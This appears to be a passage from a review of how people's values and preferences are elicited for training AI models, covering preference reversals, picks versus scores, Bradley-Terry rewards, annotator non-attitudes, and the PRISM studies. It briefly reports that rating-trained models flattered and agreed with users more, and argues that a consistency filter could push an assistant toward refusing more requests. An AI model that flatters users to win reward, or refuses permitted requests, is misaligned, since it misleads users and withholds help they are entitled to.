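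Methods can show low agreement even if none of them has failed. In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring how important an attribute is to people and found a lack of validity among them. They argue that importance has several dimensions and that the methods measure different ones. On that view, a free list and a grid could both be right about Ines, because the list records what comes to her mind and the grid records what distinguishes the drafts. The developer would have to decide which of these he wanted before calling either answer wrong.

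Other comparisons have found more agreement between methods. Bech-Larsen and Nielsen (1999), in *A comparison of five elicitation techniques for elicitation of attributes*, applied five techniques to vegetable oil, which they chose as a "low involvement" product, one that people buy without much thought. Techniques in this field range from complex interviews that draw out the product attributes each person has in mind to simply having people pick attributes from a list. Bech-Larsen and Nielsen found a number of differences but concluded that the choice of technique did not matter very much. Agreement may be easier to get for a product like vegetable oil, since it has few attributes for people to mention.

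### Why the results differ

The question people answered probably explains part of the disagreement. In the tissue experiment, free listers named the attributes relevant to how they perceived the products, while the other two groups said what made some products similar and others different. The formats therefore differed in the question as well as the task. Breivik and Supphellen (2003), in *Elicitation of product attributes in an evaluation context*, tried to separate the two. They distinguished *perceptual* attributes, which people use to tell products apart, from *evaluative* ones, which they use to judge how good a product is. They then compared three techniques, one in two variants, all in the context of evaluating a product.

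Breivik and Supphellen expected small differences between elicitation techniques, because people judge a product by only a few prominent attributes, and any reasonable technique should find those. They compared the techniques on several measures, including how important the attributes were and how well they predicted people's judgments. The results matched their expectation, and they concluded that bias from the method is not a serious problem for evaluative attributes.

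This result is encouraging for research on values, because values are also standards for judging. It suggests that a comparison would come closer to a free description if the interviewer asked Ines which draft is better and why, and not just how the drafts differ. But Breivik and Supphellen had people evaluate a product in every condition, so their result does not apply to an ordinary grid, which starts from similarity. They also did not test whether the methods produced equally abstract attributes. Two methods could predict a purchase equally well even if one produced "low fat" and the other "healthy".

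Another likely reason is that the free listers at the farmers' market had just handled twelve brands, so visible features were as fresh in their minds as in anyone else's. This probably reduced the contrast between formats, but it explains the disagreement with the 1997 experiment only if the people there had less to look at. How broadly the researcher poses the question also matters. In two studies from 1987, Johnson and Fornell found that people described broad categories of products in more abstract terms than single brands. By analogy, "What do you want from an assistant?" might get more abstract answers than "What do you want from this reply?", even though both are open questions.

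The products may also have contributed. The European survey of sheep and goat meat showed that meat gives people a reason to talk about health, pleasure and disgust. Paper towels are harder to discuss abstractly, and if people have little to say about them beyond softness and price in any format, the formats can't differ much in abstraction. Familiarity with a product might reduce or increase the effect of format. People who buy a product every week may have settled reasons to report in any format, or they may buy it out of habit and think of reasons only when asked.

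Differences between samples are a weaker explanation. Three quarters of the people at the farmers' market had a college degree, and more than two thirds were women. Random assignment keeps the sample's makeup from favoring one format within the experiment. But people who are used to explaining themselves might use general terms under any format, which would make the effect smaller than elsewhere.

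Researchers have also disagreed about which method is best because they had different goals. John Nolan (1971), in *Identifying the dimensions of brand image*, tested five techniques for finding the attitudes that a brand survey should cover, and thought that asking people to compare brands was likely to be the most fruitful. Hogan, Romaniuk and Faulkner (2016), in *Comparing Approaches to Elicit Brand Attributes both Face-to-face and Online*, preferred free elicitation in face-to-face interviews. It produced more attributes than the repertory grid or two less direct methods, one based on metaphors, and interviewees liked it. A survey needs dimensions on which brands differ, and people name these almost directly when they compare brands. Free elicitation has the better record for producing a large and varied list, although the tissue experiment suggests that the extra variety comes more from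 differences between people than from longer answers.

### From products to personal values

All of these experiments are about product attributes, so applying their results to moral or life values is an inference. It is a large inference from paper towels to honesty, partly because some things count as abstract in this research that would not in research on values. The table for the tissue experiment lists functional benefits as abstract, but a laddering interviewer would class them as consequences and keep asking why they matter. None of the lists from that experiment contains a value like independence.

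The inference is strongest for the effect of examples. People comparing things in front of them tend to name visible differences, and there is no obvious reason this would hold for rolls of tissue but not for AI replies. The inference is weaker for the size of the effect. People may have thought about honesty or family for decades, which could make their answers steadier than their answers about tissue. But they may also want to look good, which is hardly a concern with paper towels, and answering in their own words gives them more room to do that than choosing between two drafts.

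No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a grid, a laddering interview or a self-description about their personal values and compared how abstract their answers were. The closest studies cover parts of the question. The study of children's descriptions compared pairs with free description, but the children were describing other people rather than their own values. Neimeyer and colleagues compared higher and lower answers within ladders but had no group that used another method. Yun and colleagues compared a questionnaire with chats, neither of which included a comparison task.

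Such an experiment would not be hard to run, but it would need more people per group than the farmers' market study, in which Brandt and Shook had between 33 and 37 for each combination of method and product. Suppose 50% of answers are abstract in self-descriptions and 35% in grids. A researcher would then need about 170 independent answers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person gives four answers, and these correlate at 0.3 with each other, she would need 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many answers, or about 80 people per format.

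Laddering would almost certainly produce the most abstract answers, since the interviewer keeps asking until the answers are abstract, so measuring abstraction would mainly check that the interviewers had followed the procedure. A more useful measure would be whether people stand by what they said. Two weeks later, the researcher could give everyone the same list of values drawn from all three formats, without saying which format each came from, and ask them to rate how much each value matters to them. If people who had laddered up to independence rated it no higher than people who had never mentioned it, that would be evidence against laddering. If people from every group rated honesty near the top, but only those who wrote a self-description had named it, the other formats would have missed a value that people cared about all along.

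## Choosing, rating and sorting AI responses

Developers who collect training data rarely ask people what they value, and usually ask them to pick the better of two replies, score a reply, or put a set of items in order. These three methods are not interchangeable, because they can lead to different rankings. Psychologists have known since 1971 that the same person can choose one of two options but give the other a higher number.

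### Two bets

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described such *preference reversals* that year in experiments with pairs of bets. Suppose a safe bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and a long shot gives a 10% chance of winning $90, so both pay $9 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet. But when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often ask more for the long shot, say $12, compared with $8 for the safe bet.

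Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward for the odds, usually by too little. When people choose, they focus more on the odds. A more general explanation, *compatibility*, is that people give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as their answer, so they rely more on the dollar prize when they answer in dollars. A third explanation is that preferences themselves can be circular: someone may prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $10, and $10 to the safe bet. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later tested these explanations against each other and traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot.

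Scoring an AI reply resembles pricing a bet, because in both tasks a person judges one option at a time and turns a reaction into a number. People pricing a bet start from the prize, which biases the price they give. That bias may not carry over to scoring replies, since a reply has no prize.

### Four ways to answer

The table shows four forms of answer that Ines could give about her assistant's drafts.

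| Form | What Ines does | What the developer can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two | Picks the shorter of two replies | How much better it is, and whether either is good |
| Score each alone | Gives one reply 62 out of 100 | Whether her 62 means the same as another person's |
| Score two side by side | Gives one reply 62 and the other 66 | What she would have given either reply alone |
| Sort many into piles of fixed size | Puts 20 drafts into five piles of four | Whether she likes the top pile or dislikes the bottom one |

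*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three main ways to adjust a language model after its initial training: imitating example answers, practicing on tasks with checkable results, and training on preferences. Lambert thinks preference data mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Nobody can look up a correct score for these qualities.

### How picks become rewards

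The Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap between two rewards into the probability that people prefer A to B. Developers know how many people picked A and want to know the rewards, so they need the formula in reverse. If p is the share who picked A and r is the reward, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 70% pick A, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favor.

A reward model learns this gap by minimizing a penalty, which for each pick is −ln of the probability the model gave to the chosen reply. If people pick A 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.69 when the model gives A a 50% chance, 0.76 at 90%, and 0.61, its lowest value, at 70%. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit exactly as well as 10.85 and 10, and picks alone can't show whether either reply is good.

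Now suppose the same people score each reply separately, and A averages 62 and B averages 66. A reward model trained to predict the scores rates B above A, the opposite of the model trained on the picks.

Response A can win more votes while response B gets the higher average score, without anyone contradicting themselves. Suppose seven out of ten people score A 5 points higher, and the other three score B 25 points higher. A wins the vote by seven to three, but B wins the average by 4 points because the average, unlike the vote, gives more weight to people with strong feelings. The totals could look the same if some people picked A and then scored B higher, which would be a true preference reversal. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to collect both picks and scores from each person and keep them linked.

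### When scores and picks disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, were among the first to compare ratings of AI replies with choices between them. Human judges scored replies one at a time from 1 to 7. Separately, judges saw the replies in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into verdicts on each pair, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie. These are the results for 500 pairs.

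| | Pick: equal | Pick: reply 1 | Pick: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: reply 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: reply 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two forms gave the same verdict on only 40.6% of the pairs. Chance agreement would have been 33%, given how often each form produced each verdict, so kappa is about 0.11. However, most of the conflicts were mild. In 45% of the pairs, one form produced a tie and the other a winner, and the winner changed in only 14.2%. About 80% of the replies scored above 4 on the seven-point scale, which makes ties common.

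Much of the disagreement in the table may also be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one judge's picks with the combined picks of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the scores and picks in the table agree 63.1% of the time. In this rough comparison, changing the form of the answer made about as much difference as changing the judge. A cleaner test would have each judge answer twice in the same form and once in the other.

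Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect of training on each kind of feedback, this time using feedback from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people. They trained one reward model on its scores and another on its picks, and had each select the best of 64 replies. Human judges then compared the selected replies with those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges picked winners, training on picks raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores, training on picks raised it by 4.3 points and training on scores by 5.0. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each form of evaluation favors models trained on the same form. The first result supports this, but the 0.7-point difference in the second is too small to add much.

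In a later study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people give both scores and comparisons. They recruited 15 experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and compared 612 pairs of them on the same qualities. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from scores. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

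The coarse scale is a more likely cause of the gap than differences in experts' harshness or in the number of judgments. An expert who has only five scores for 50 paintings has to give many of them the same one, so a 100-point scale might close part of the gap. Differences in harshness, where one expert's 3 is another's 4, are a common explanation, but they can't explain this result by themselves. Kendall's W depends only on the order in which each expert ranks the paintings, and a harsh expert can have the same order as a generous one. Although each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per quality and received only one score from each expert, Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalized the number of judgments.

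Scores were still useful for setting the scale. Comparisons within a genre could not show whether its best painting deserved a 5 or a 3, so Zhao and colleagues fitted the rankings to scores that the experts agreed on. A developer could likewise have Ines pick between most drafts and score a few that she finds clearly good or bad.

Judgments can also change with how the replies are presented, even when people rate them in the same way. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people in the United States either read AI replies or heard them in a synthetic voice. For each prompt, they scored two replies on sliders without visible numbers, then picked one or declared a tie. The average scores of readers and listeners favored the same reply for 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than expected by chance.

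Some of that mismatch must be noise, since agreement was higher for pairs with a clear winner. A second group of readers would have shown how much was noise. But the effect of hearing the replies differed between prompts by more than chance would explain, so the voice changed some verdicts. Broukhim and colleagues also found that one person's scores are a poor guide to other people's. A single reader's scores had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for the average of about nine readers.

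Everyone in the experiment gave both scores and a pick. Readers who declared a winner had scored the two replies 42 points apart on average, and listeners 28 points apart. Listeners needed a smaller difference to declare a winner, which picks alone would not have shown.

### Sorting under a quota

In a *Q-sort*, a person sorts a set of statements into columns with a fixed number of places. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 statements about moral values into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. The two outermost columns had 8 places each and the middle one had 28. One finished sort orders 8,544 of the 9,730 possible pairs of statements, and the rest are tied because both statements are in the same column. Participants also had to explain each of their 16 most extreme placements in a sentence or two.

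The analysis then groups people whose sorts are similar. Zheng and colleagues found three shared viewpoints, which they named "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". The first was the largest, represented by 22 of the 35 participants. Leaving out any one participant hardly changed the viewpoints.

A forced sort answers Schwartz's objection to agree-or-disagree surveys, because people can't put everything at the top. But the quota also creates distinctions, since Ines would have to put eight statements in the top column whether she had three principles she would never give up or thirty. She might reject a statement in the bottom column, or accept it but consider it less urgent than the rest. Her ranking also wouldn't show which replies she would pick, because people can endorse an abstract principle and still dislike a reply that follows it.

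Zheng and colleagues had no group that rated the statements freely, so it is unknown whether the quota changes people's priorities. Most of their results concern 12 language models, which they compared with the three human viewpoints.

### Answers without a preference

People can choose, rate or sort AI responses even when they have no view about them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether an annotation expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They build on the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question twice, months apart. Such people have a *non-attitude* rather than a real view, and they answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

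Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of annotation. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations with AI models. In each example, one person gave very different scores to the same reply.

| Type | Reply | Scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
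| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact: the task or instrument failed | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task |
| Genuine preference, perhaps still unsettled | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it |

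To tell the types apart, they propose testing whether people answer consistently over time, when the wording or the order of the replies changes, and across items about the same value. These four tests cannot detect when people understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both can apply their own meaning consistently for years.

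Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Non-attitudes therefore make up 57% of these large inconsistencies, but their share of all annotations is unknown. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues used their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistency about greetings and thanks as a non-attitude.

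In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

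The averages suggest that people's scores differed for more than one reason. For the reactor pair, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, so it alarmed people in general. For a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave the two questions very different scores, but the averages were only one point apart. Some people scored the first question higher and others the second, as they would if they were careless or read the details differently. The first question specified that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses, and the second asked for detailed steps. One researcher had decided that these requests were equivalent, and some annotators may reasonably have disagreed.

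### No value, or a change of context?

Preferences can be constructed without people answering at random. A person may hold a steady value but apply it differently because something else has changed. In PRISM, one person scored a polite "You're welcome" 100 once and 50 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a non-attitude, on the grounds that nobody could care that much about a polite formula. But they also note that PRISM's scores are judgments of whole conversations. Someone might well give the closing line 100 after excellent advice and 50 after mediocre advice. Even the three scores for "Hi there!" might reflect what the person was comparing it with, though carelessness seems at least as likely.

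People can change their picks without changing what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows this in an experiment with a known goal. People compared short stretches of driving in a game. Throughout the experiment, the vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. One driver can earn more points in the stretch shown while another makes better decisions, so "better" has at least two sensible meanings. Training people to use one of these meanings, or showing them the relevant calculation, brought their picks close to that meaning. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, significant in some settings but not in others.

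Inconsistency alone can't show that someone has no relevant value. A developer would get better evidence by repeating an item in the same context and asking the rater why her score changed. If Ines scores a reply 40 on Monday and 80 on Thursday, she may explain that on Thursday she imagined a customer who had just lost a pet. That would suggest warmth matters to her in some situations, although people sometimes invent reasons when asked. If she can't say what changed, that is some evidence of a non-attitude.

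Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider someone who picks A in 75% of contexts to have a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. But they object to treating that preference like an answer from someone who has no view, or whose answer depends on which reply came first. They also argue that inattention does not explain all the inconsistency, because some remains among people who pass attention checks.

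### What a filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They again used PluriHarms and grouped its prompts into themes such as privacy. For each person, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in an equally large random set of that person's scores, and they counted people with a low ratio as consistent. They then repeatedly drew five people per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful or not by majority, with a score of 50 as the threshold.

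Compared with labels from everyone, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine the two counts. Removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of the labels. Removing a random half might also have changed some labels, so that comparison is needed to know how much of the change came from filtering by consistency.

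A more serious problem is that the ratio measures how much a person's scores vary across different requests, not whether they give the same request the same score twice. Suppose a privacy theme contains five requests, from looking up where a chief executive studied to tracking a former partner. Annotator 1 scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Annotator 2 scores them 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80. If a random set of either person's scores has a variance of 1,000, their ratios are 0.8 and 0.014. The filter would probably remove Annotator 1 for distinguishing mild requests from serious ones, even though they might give exactly the same scores next week. It would also remove someone who answers at random, since their ratio would be close to 1.

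This could explain why the "consistent" half scored requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments lean toward permissiveness. But people who treat everything in a theme as dangerous will give uniformly high scores, while people who make exceptions will give lower, more varied ones. If the filter is separating these two groups, a developer who used it to clean data would inadvertently make a policy decision by training the assistant to refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether filtering improves a reward model.

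Repeating items would be a better basis for a filter and would cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each annotator's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But a developer who deletes every unstable answer will still lose answers from people who are torn between two things they care about. Someone who scores the neutral answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54 may want an assistant to be fair and also to take a stand. The developer could learn about both wishes by asking about the two scores. If the scores are deleted instead, the reward model will be trained on people who had only one of those wishes.

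## What people say they want from AI and what they reward

If a survey asked Ines how important it is that her assistant gives factual answers, she would probably push the slider close to the top, as would nearly everyone else. To find out whether she also scores factual replies higher than long or friendly ones, researchers need her scores for particular replies as well as her general statements.

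### The PRISM dataset

PRISM, the dataset with the inconsistent scores for "Hi there!", covers both what people say they want from AI and what they reward. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in November and December 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants completed a survey and then each held about six conversations with AI models.

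| Stage | What participants did | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Rated how important it is that an AI is factual, safe, creative and so on | Sliders for a fixed list of abstract attributes |
| Survey | Described how an AI should behave, and what they value in life | Free text |
| Conversation | Wrote a prompt and scored up to four replies from different models | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" |
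| Afterwards | Rated their top reply on the same attributes, and how much each had mattered to their choice | Sliders for the same list |
| Afterwards | Commented on the conversation | Free text |

People chose their own prompts, but two conversations were meant to be about their values and two about something controversial. The 21 models had instructions to keep replies under about 50 words, so that length would not tire people or sway their scores.

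On the importance sliders, people rated helpfulness, factuality and good writing between 87 and 90 out of 100 on average. They rated reflecting their own values only 54 on average, and disagreed widely about it. Kirk and colleagues noticed that these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for their choices, and suggested that the conversations, the models or the task design might explain this.

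### Comparing replies to the same prompt

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this weak link in a working paper, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analyzed the first round of each conversation, a total of 29,347 replies scored by 1,396 people.

Some people score generously, and some prompts are harder to answer than others, so Chen and colleagues compared only replies to the same prompt. Suppose Ines asks whether oleander is safe for dogs and scores four replies 80, 70, 40 and 30. Her average is 55, so the analysis treats the first reply as 25 points better than average. Someone who scored every reply 15 points higher would produce the same differences. Chen and colleagues also adjusted for where each reply appeared on the screen and which model wrote it, since a good model might happen to write long replies.

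They then measured twelve features of the text. Seven were meant to stand in for attributes from the survey, and the survey did not cover the other five. The table shows how the score changed when a reply was one standard deviation higher on a feature, with the other features held constant.

| Feature | Stands in for | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not in the survey | +5.56 |
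| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" phrases | Not in the survey | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Not in the survey | +1.93 |
| Few defects, such as broken-off sentences | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safety | +0.05 |

Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with scores, although nobody had rated its importance. The model and screen position accounted for 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

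The result for length also applies to a narrow range. Half of the replies had 57 words or fewer, and at that length an extra sentence may well contain something the reader needs. Ines could agree with the people in PRISM about a 30-word reply and still prefer a 150-word reply to a 400-word one.

### Relative importance

Most people rate most attributes as important, which is the problem Schwartz saw in agree-or-disagree surveys. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at which attributes each person rated above their own average. They subtracted that average from each rating and divided the result by the standard deviation of the person's ratings.

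Suppose Ines rates factuality and helpfulness 95, good writing and safety 90, multiple viewpoints 70, and creativity and her own values 60. Her ratings average 80, with a standard deviation of about 15, so factuality has a relative importance of about +1.0 and creativity about −1.3.

This makes people who use different parts of the slider comparable. But someone whose ratings all lie between 88 and 92 gets priorities as pronounced as Ines's, even if the small gaps between their ratings mean nothing. Thirty-three people rated all seven attributes the same, so Chen and colleagues had to leave them out of this analysis.

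### Three ways to measure an attribute

To test whether Ines rewards factual replies, a researcher has to know how factual each reply is. Nobody had checked the replies in PRISM for accuracy, so Chen and colleagues used three indirect measures of each attribute.

The simplest is a *text proxy*, a single feature that a program can count. The proxy for factuality was the number of numerals and capitalized words per 100 words, so a reply full of invented names and dates would score high.

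The next measure is a weighted combination of all twelve features. It comes from the *lens model* of judgment, which Chen and colleagues trace to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's 1955 work. In this model, people can't observe a quality such as accuracy directly, so they infer it from visible *cues*. Ines may not know whether a reply about oleander is right, but she may trust it more if it names the poison or goes into detail. Chen and colleagues weighted each feature by how well it predicted people's ratings of their chosen reply on the attribute. People rated longer replies as more factual, but the density of numbers and names made almost no difference.

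For the last measure, Chen and colleagues used the average rating that other participants gave the model on that attribute. They calculated these averages from half of the participants and tested them on the other half. The measure describes the model, not the individual reply, so if people generally found a model factual, its mistakes count as factual too.

The table shows how much people's scores followed their priorities, averaged over the seven attributes. A value of 1 would mean that when an attribute's relative importance to someone rises by one, they give one more point to a reply that is one standard deviation higher on it.

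| Measure of the attribute | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Weighted combination of features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Stated priorities therefore matched scores when the attribute was defined by other people's perceptions, but not when it was defined by text proxies. Chen and colleagues repeated the whole calculation on resampled sets of participants, and 95% of the differences between these two measures fell between 0.16 and 1.12. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The weighted combination fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either.

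These effects ranged from 1.50 points for helpfulness to 0.17 for reflecting the person's own values, and even the largest is small next to the 5.56 points for length. The low figure for personal values makes sense, because a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect Ines's.

People might also have given high ratings on every attribute to models they liked, and the models' average ratings on different attributes did correlate strongly, at 0.92. But after Chen and colleagues removed what the attributes had in common, priorities were still associated with scores, with a coefficient of 0.29. When they deliberately paired priorities with the wrong attributes, such as safety with creativity, the average coefficient was −0.06. People who particularly cared about one attribute therefore tended to favor models that others considered strong on it.

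### Requests for shorter or longer answers

The comments were a better guide to how people treated length. A rule-based search for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail" found that 7% of participants asked for shorter replies at least once and 24% asked for longer ones. The true shares are probably higher, because an independent coder's check suggested that the search missed about four in five requests.

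Chen and colleagues then subtracted the share of a person's other conversations in which they asked for longer replies from the share in which they asked for shorter ones. The reward for length fell by 0.78 points for each increase of one standard deviation in this difference. If the relationship is linear, someone who asked for shorter replies in half of their other conversations would reward length by about 2.5 points instead of 5.56, and someone who asked for longer replies in half of them would reward it by about 8.6.

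The link remained when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, so people were not just explaining the scores they had just given. Oddly, comments from the same conversation showed no detectable link. One possible reason is that people were commenting on a conversation with the model they had scored highest, so somebody who complained that it wrote too much may have given its long first reply the top score.

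People's relative priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length, which is less surprising given that none of the sliders mentioned length. The comments and sliders differed in topic and timing as well as format, so comparing them can't show that concrete statements are better than abstract ones. It does show that developers can learn something about how long replies should be from what people write about length.

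People who said they chose a reply because it was factual had usually also rated it as factual. The standardized association between the two answers was 0.55, compared with 0.045 or less for any measured feature of the text. But people answered the two questions one after the other, and the wording was nearly the same. They may have been describing a good impression of the reply without knowing what had caused it, as research on the limits of introspection would suggest.

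### Predicting the next choice

People differed in how much they rewarded length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal replies.

Finding those people is much harder. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only about 0.02. Simulations showed that such low correlations are normal with six conversations per person, even if the differences between people are real. Patterns may be easier to find in groups. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated how readers of creative writing weigh textual features and sorted them into two clusters.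 Most general readers belonged to one cluster, while literature students were spread over both.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether personal information helps predict which of two replies someone will score higher. A *pooled* model, which treats everyone the same, was right for 65.8% of pairs. They added one kind of information at a time.

| Change to the prediction | Gain in percentage points |
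|---|---|
| Add the person's comments about length, format and refusals | 0.13 |
| Add which models the person had liked | 0.13 |
| Add the person's description of how an AI should behave | 0.06 |
| Add stated priorities, with attributes measured by others' perceptions | 0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, with attributes measured from the text | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
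| Use a stronger pooled model instead, with no personal information | 1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, compared with one in 90 for the stronger pooled model. Only the gain from comments had a 95% interval above zero, and with a dozen comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. Some additions lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned patterns that did not hold for new people.

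These figures measure what this method could extract from six conversations, not how much Ines's wishes matter to her. Her rule about dogs would add almost nothing to the average accuracy because it applies to so few prompts.

### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 people from PRISM for an experiment in September 2025 in which participants judged personalized models. Participants saw the descriptions they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave. Although most now used AI far more often, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, so asking people to write a new description would have been a harder test. But nearly half edited the text when given the chance, mostly in small ways.

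Participants then compared four models without knowing which was which. All were versions of Meta's Llama.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM scores and adapted to the participant's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM scores | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

After full conversations, participants rated the individually adapted model 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one trained on everyone's scores. They rated it 5.78 points higher than the generic model, so most of the improvement came from preferences that people shared. Personal information also produced small gains in the reanalysis of PRISM.

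The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence against asking people what they want. About half of the participants got a model given only demographic facts about them. The others got a model given a summary that also drew on their stated preferences and past conversations, and they rated it about as highly as the generic model. The models given descriptions also wrote the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained ones. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that people would choose a reply by 57%. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, people no longer chose the models given descriptions significantly less often. Kirk and colleagues also caution that the models were small and the prompts were not optimized.

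Participants rewarded some qualities that few would list as principles. The trained models flattered and agreed with people more than the other two did. With length held constant, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of such behavior on a ten-point scale, and 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity. Training only on ratings would strengthen both qualities, although people might object to the flattery if asked.

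Which model people seemed to prefer also depended on how they expressed the preference. In 72% of cases, the model a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. But the model they said they preferred was the one they wrote to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

### Readers' tastes in fiction

Stories and poems are a different test of stated preferences, because people have read them for years and may know their own taste. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 readers about their habits, favorite genres and the qualities they look for, such as a gripping plot or rich language. Each reader then picked the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The survey came first because reading the texts might have changed how people described their taste.

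A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.7% accuracy. For the same readers, models that used the survey answers, with or without examples of choices, were between 51% and 62% accurate. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences had limited use.

The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Chung and colleagues tested the best model after each of ten rounds of training and reported its highest accuracy on the test pairs. This inflates the result, especially with only ten test pairs. Random guessing would score about 74% on the best of ten separate attempts. The actual inflation is smaller because successive rounds of training resemble each other, but it could still be considerable. Logistic regression on the reader's own choices, a simpler method without this problem, was right about 62% of the time. A language model that saw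 only the reader's survey answers and demographics reached 61%.

The survey may have contributed little to that 61%, since a language model can partly predict what most readers like without it. A cleaner comparison is between two versions of the same model that were both given five of a reader's choices. The version that was also given the reader's survey answers and demographics was 59.2% accurate, compared with 56.5% for the other, so the readers' statements seem to have helped a little.

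A poor match between the survey and the task may have been part of the problem. The texts were 150-word excerpts, so someone who reads for a gripping plot had little plot to judge. Chung and colleagues also suggest that 60 people may be too few for a model to learn how statements relate to choices.

### Competing explanations for the gap

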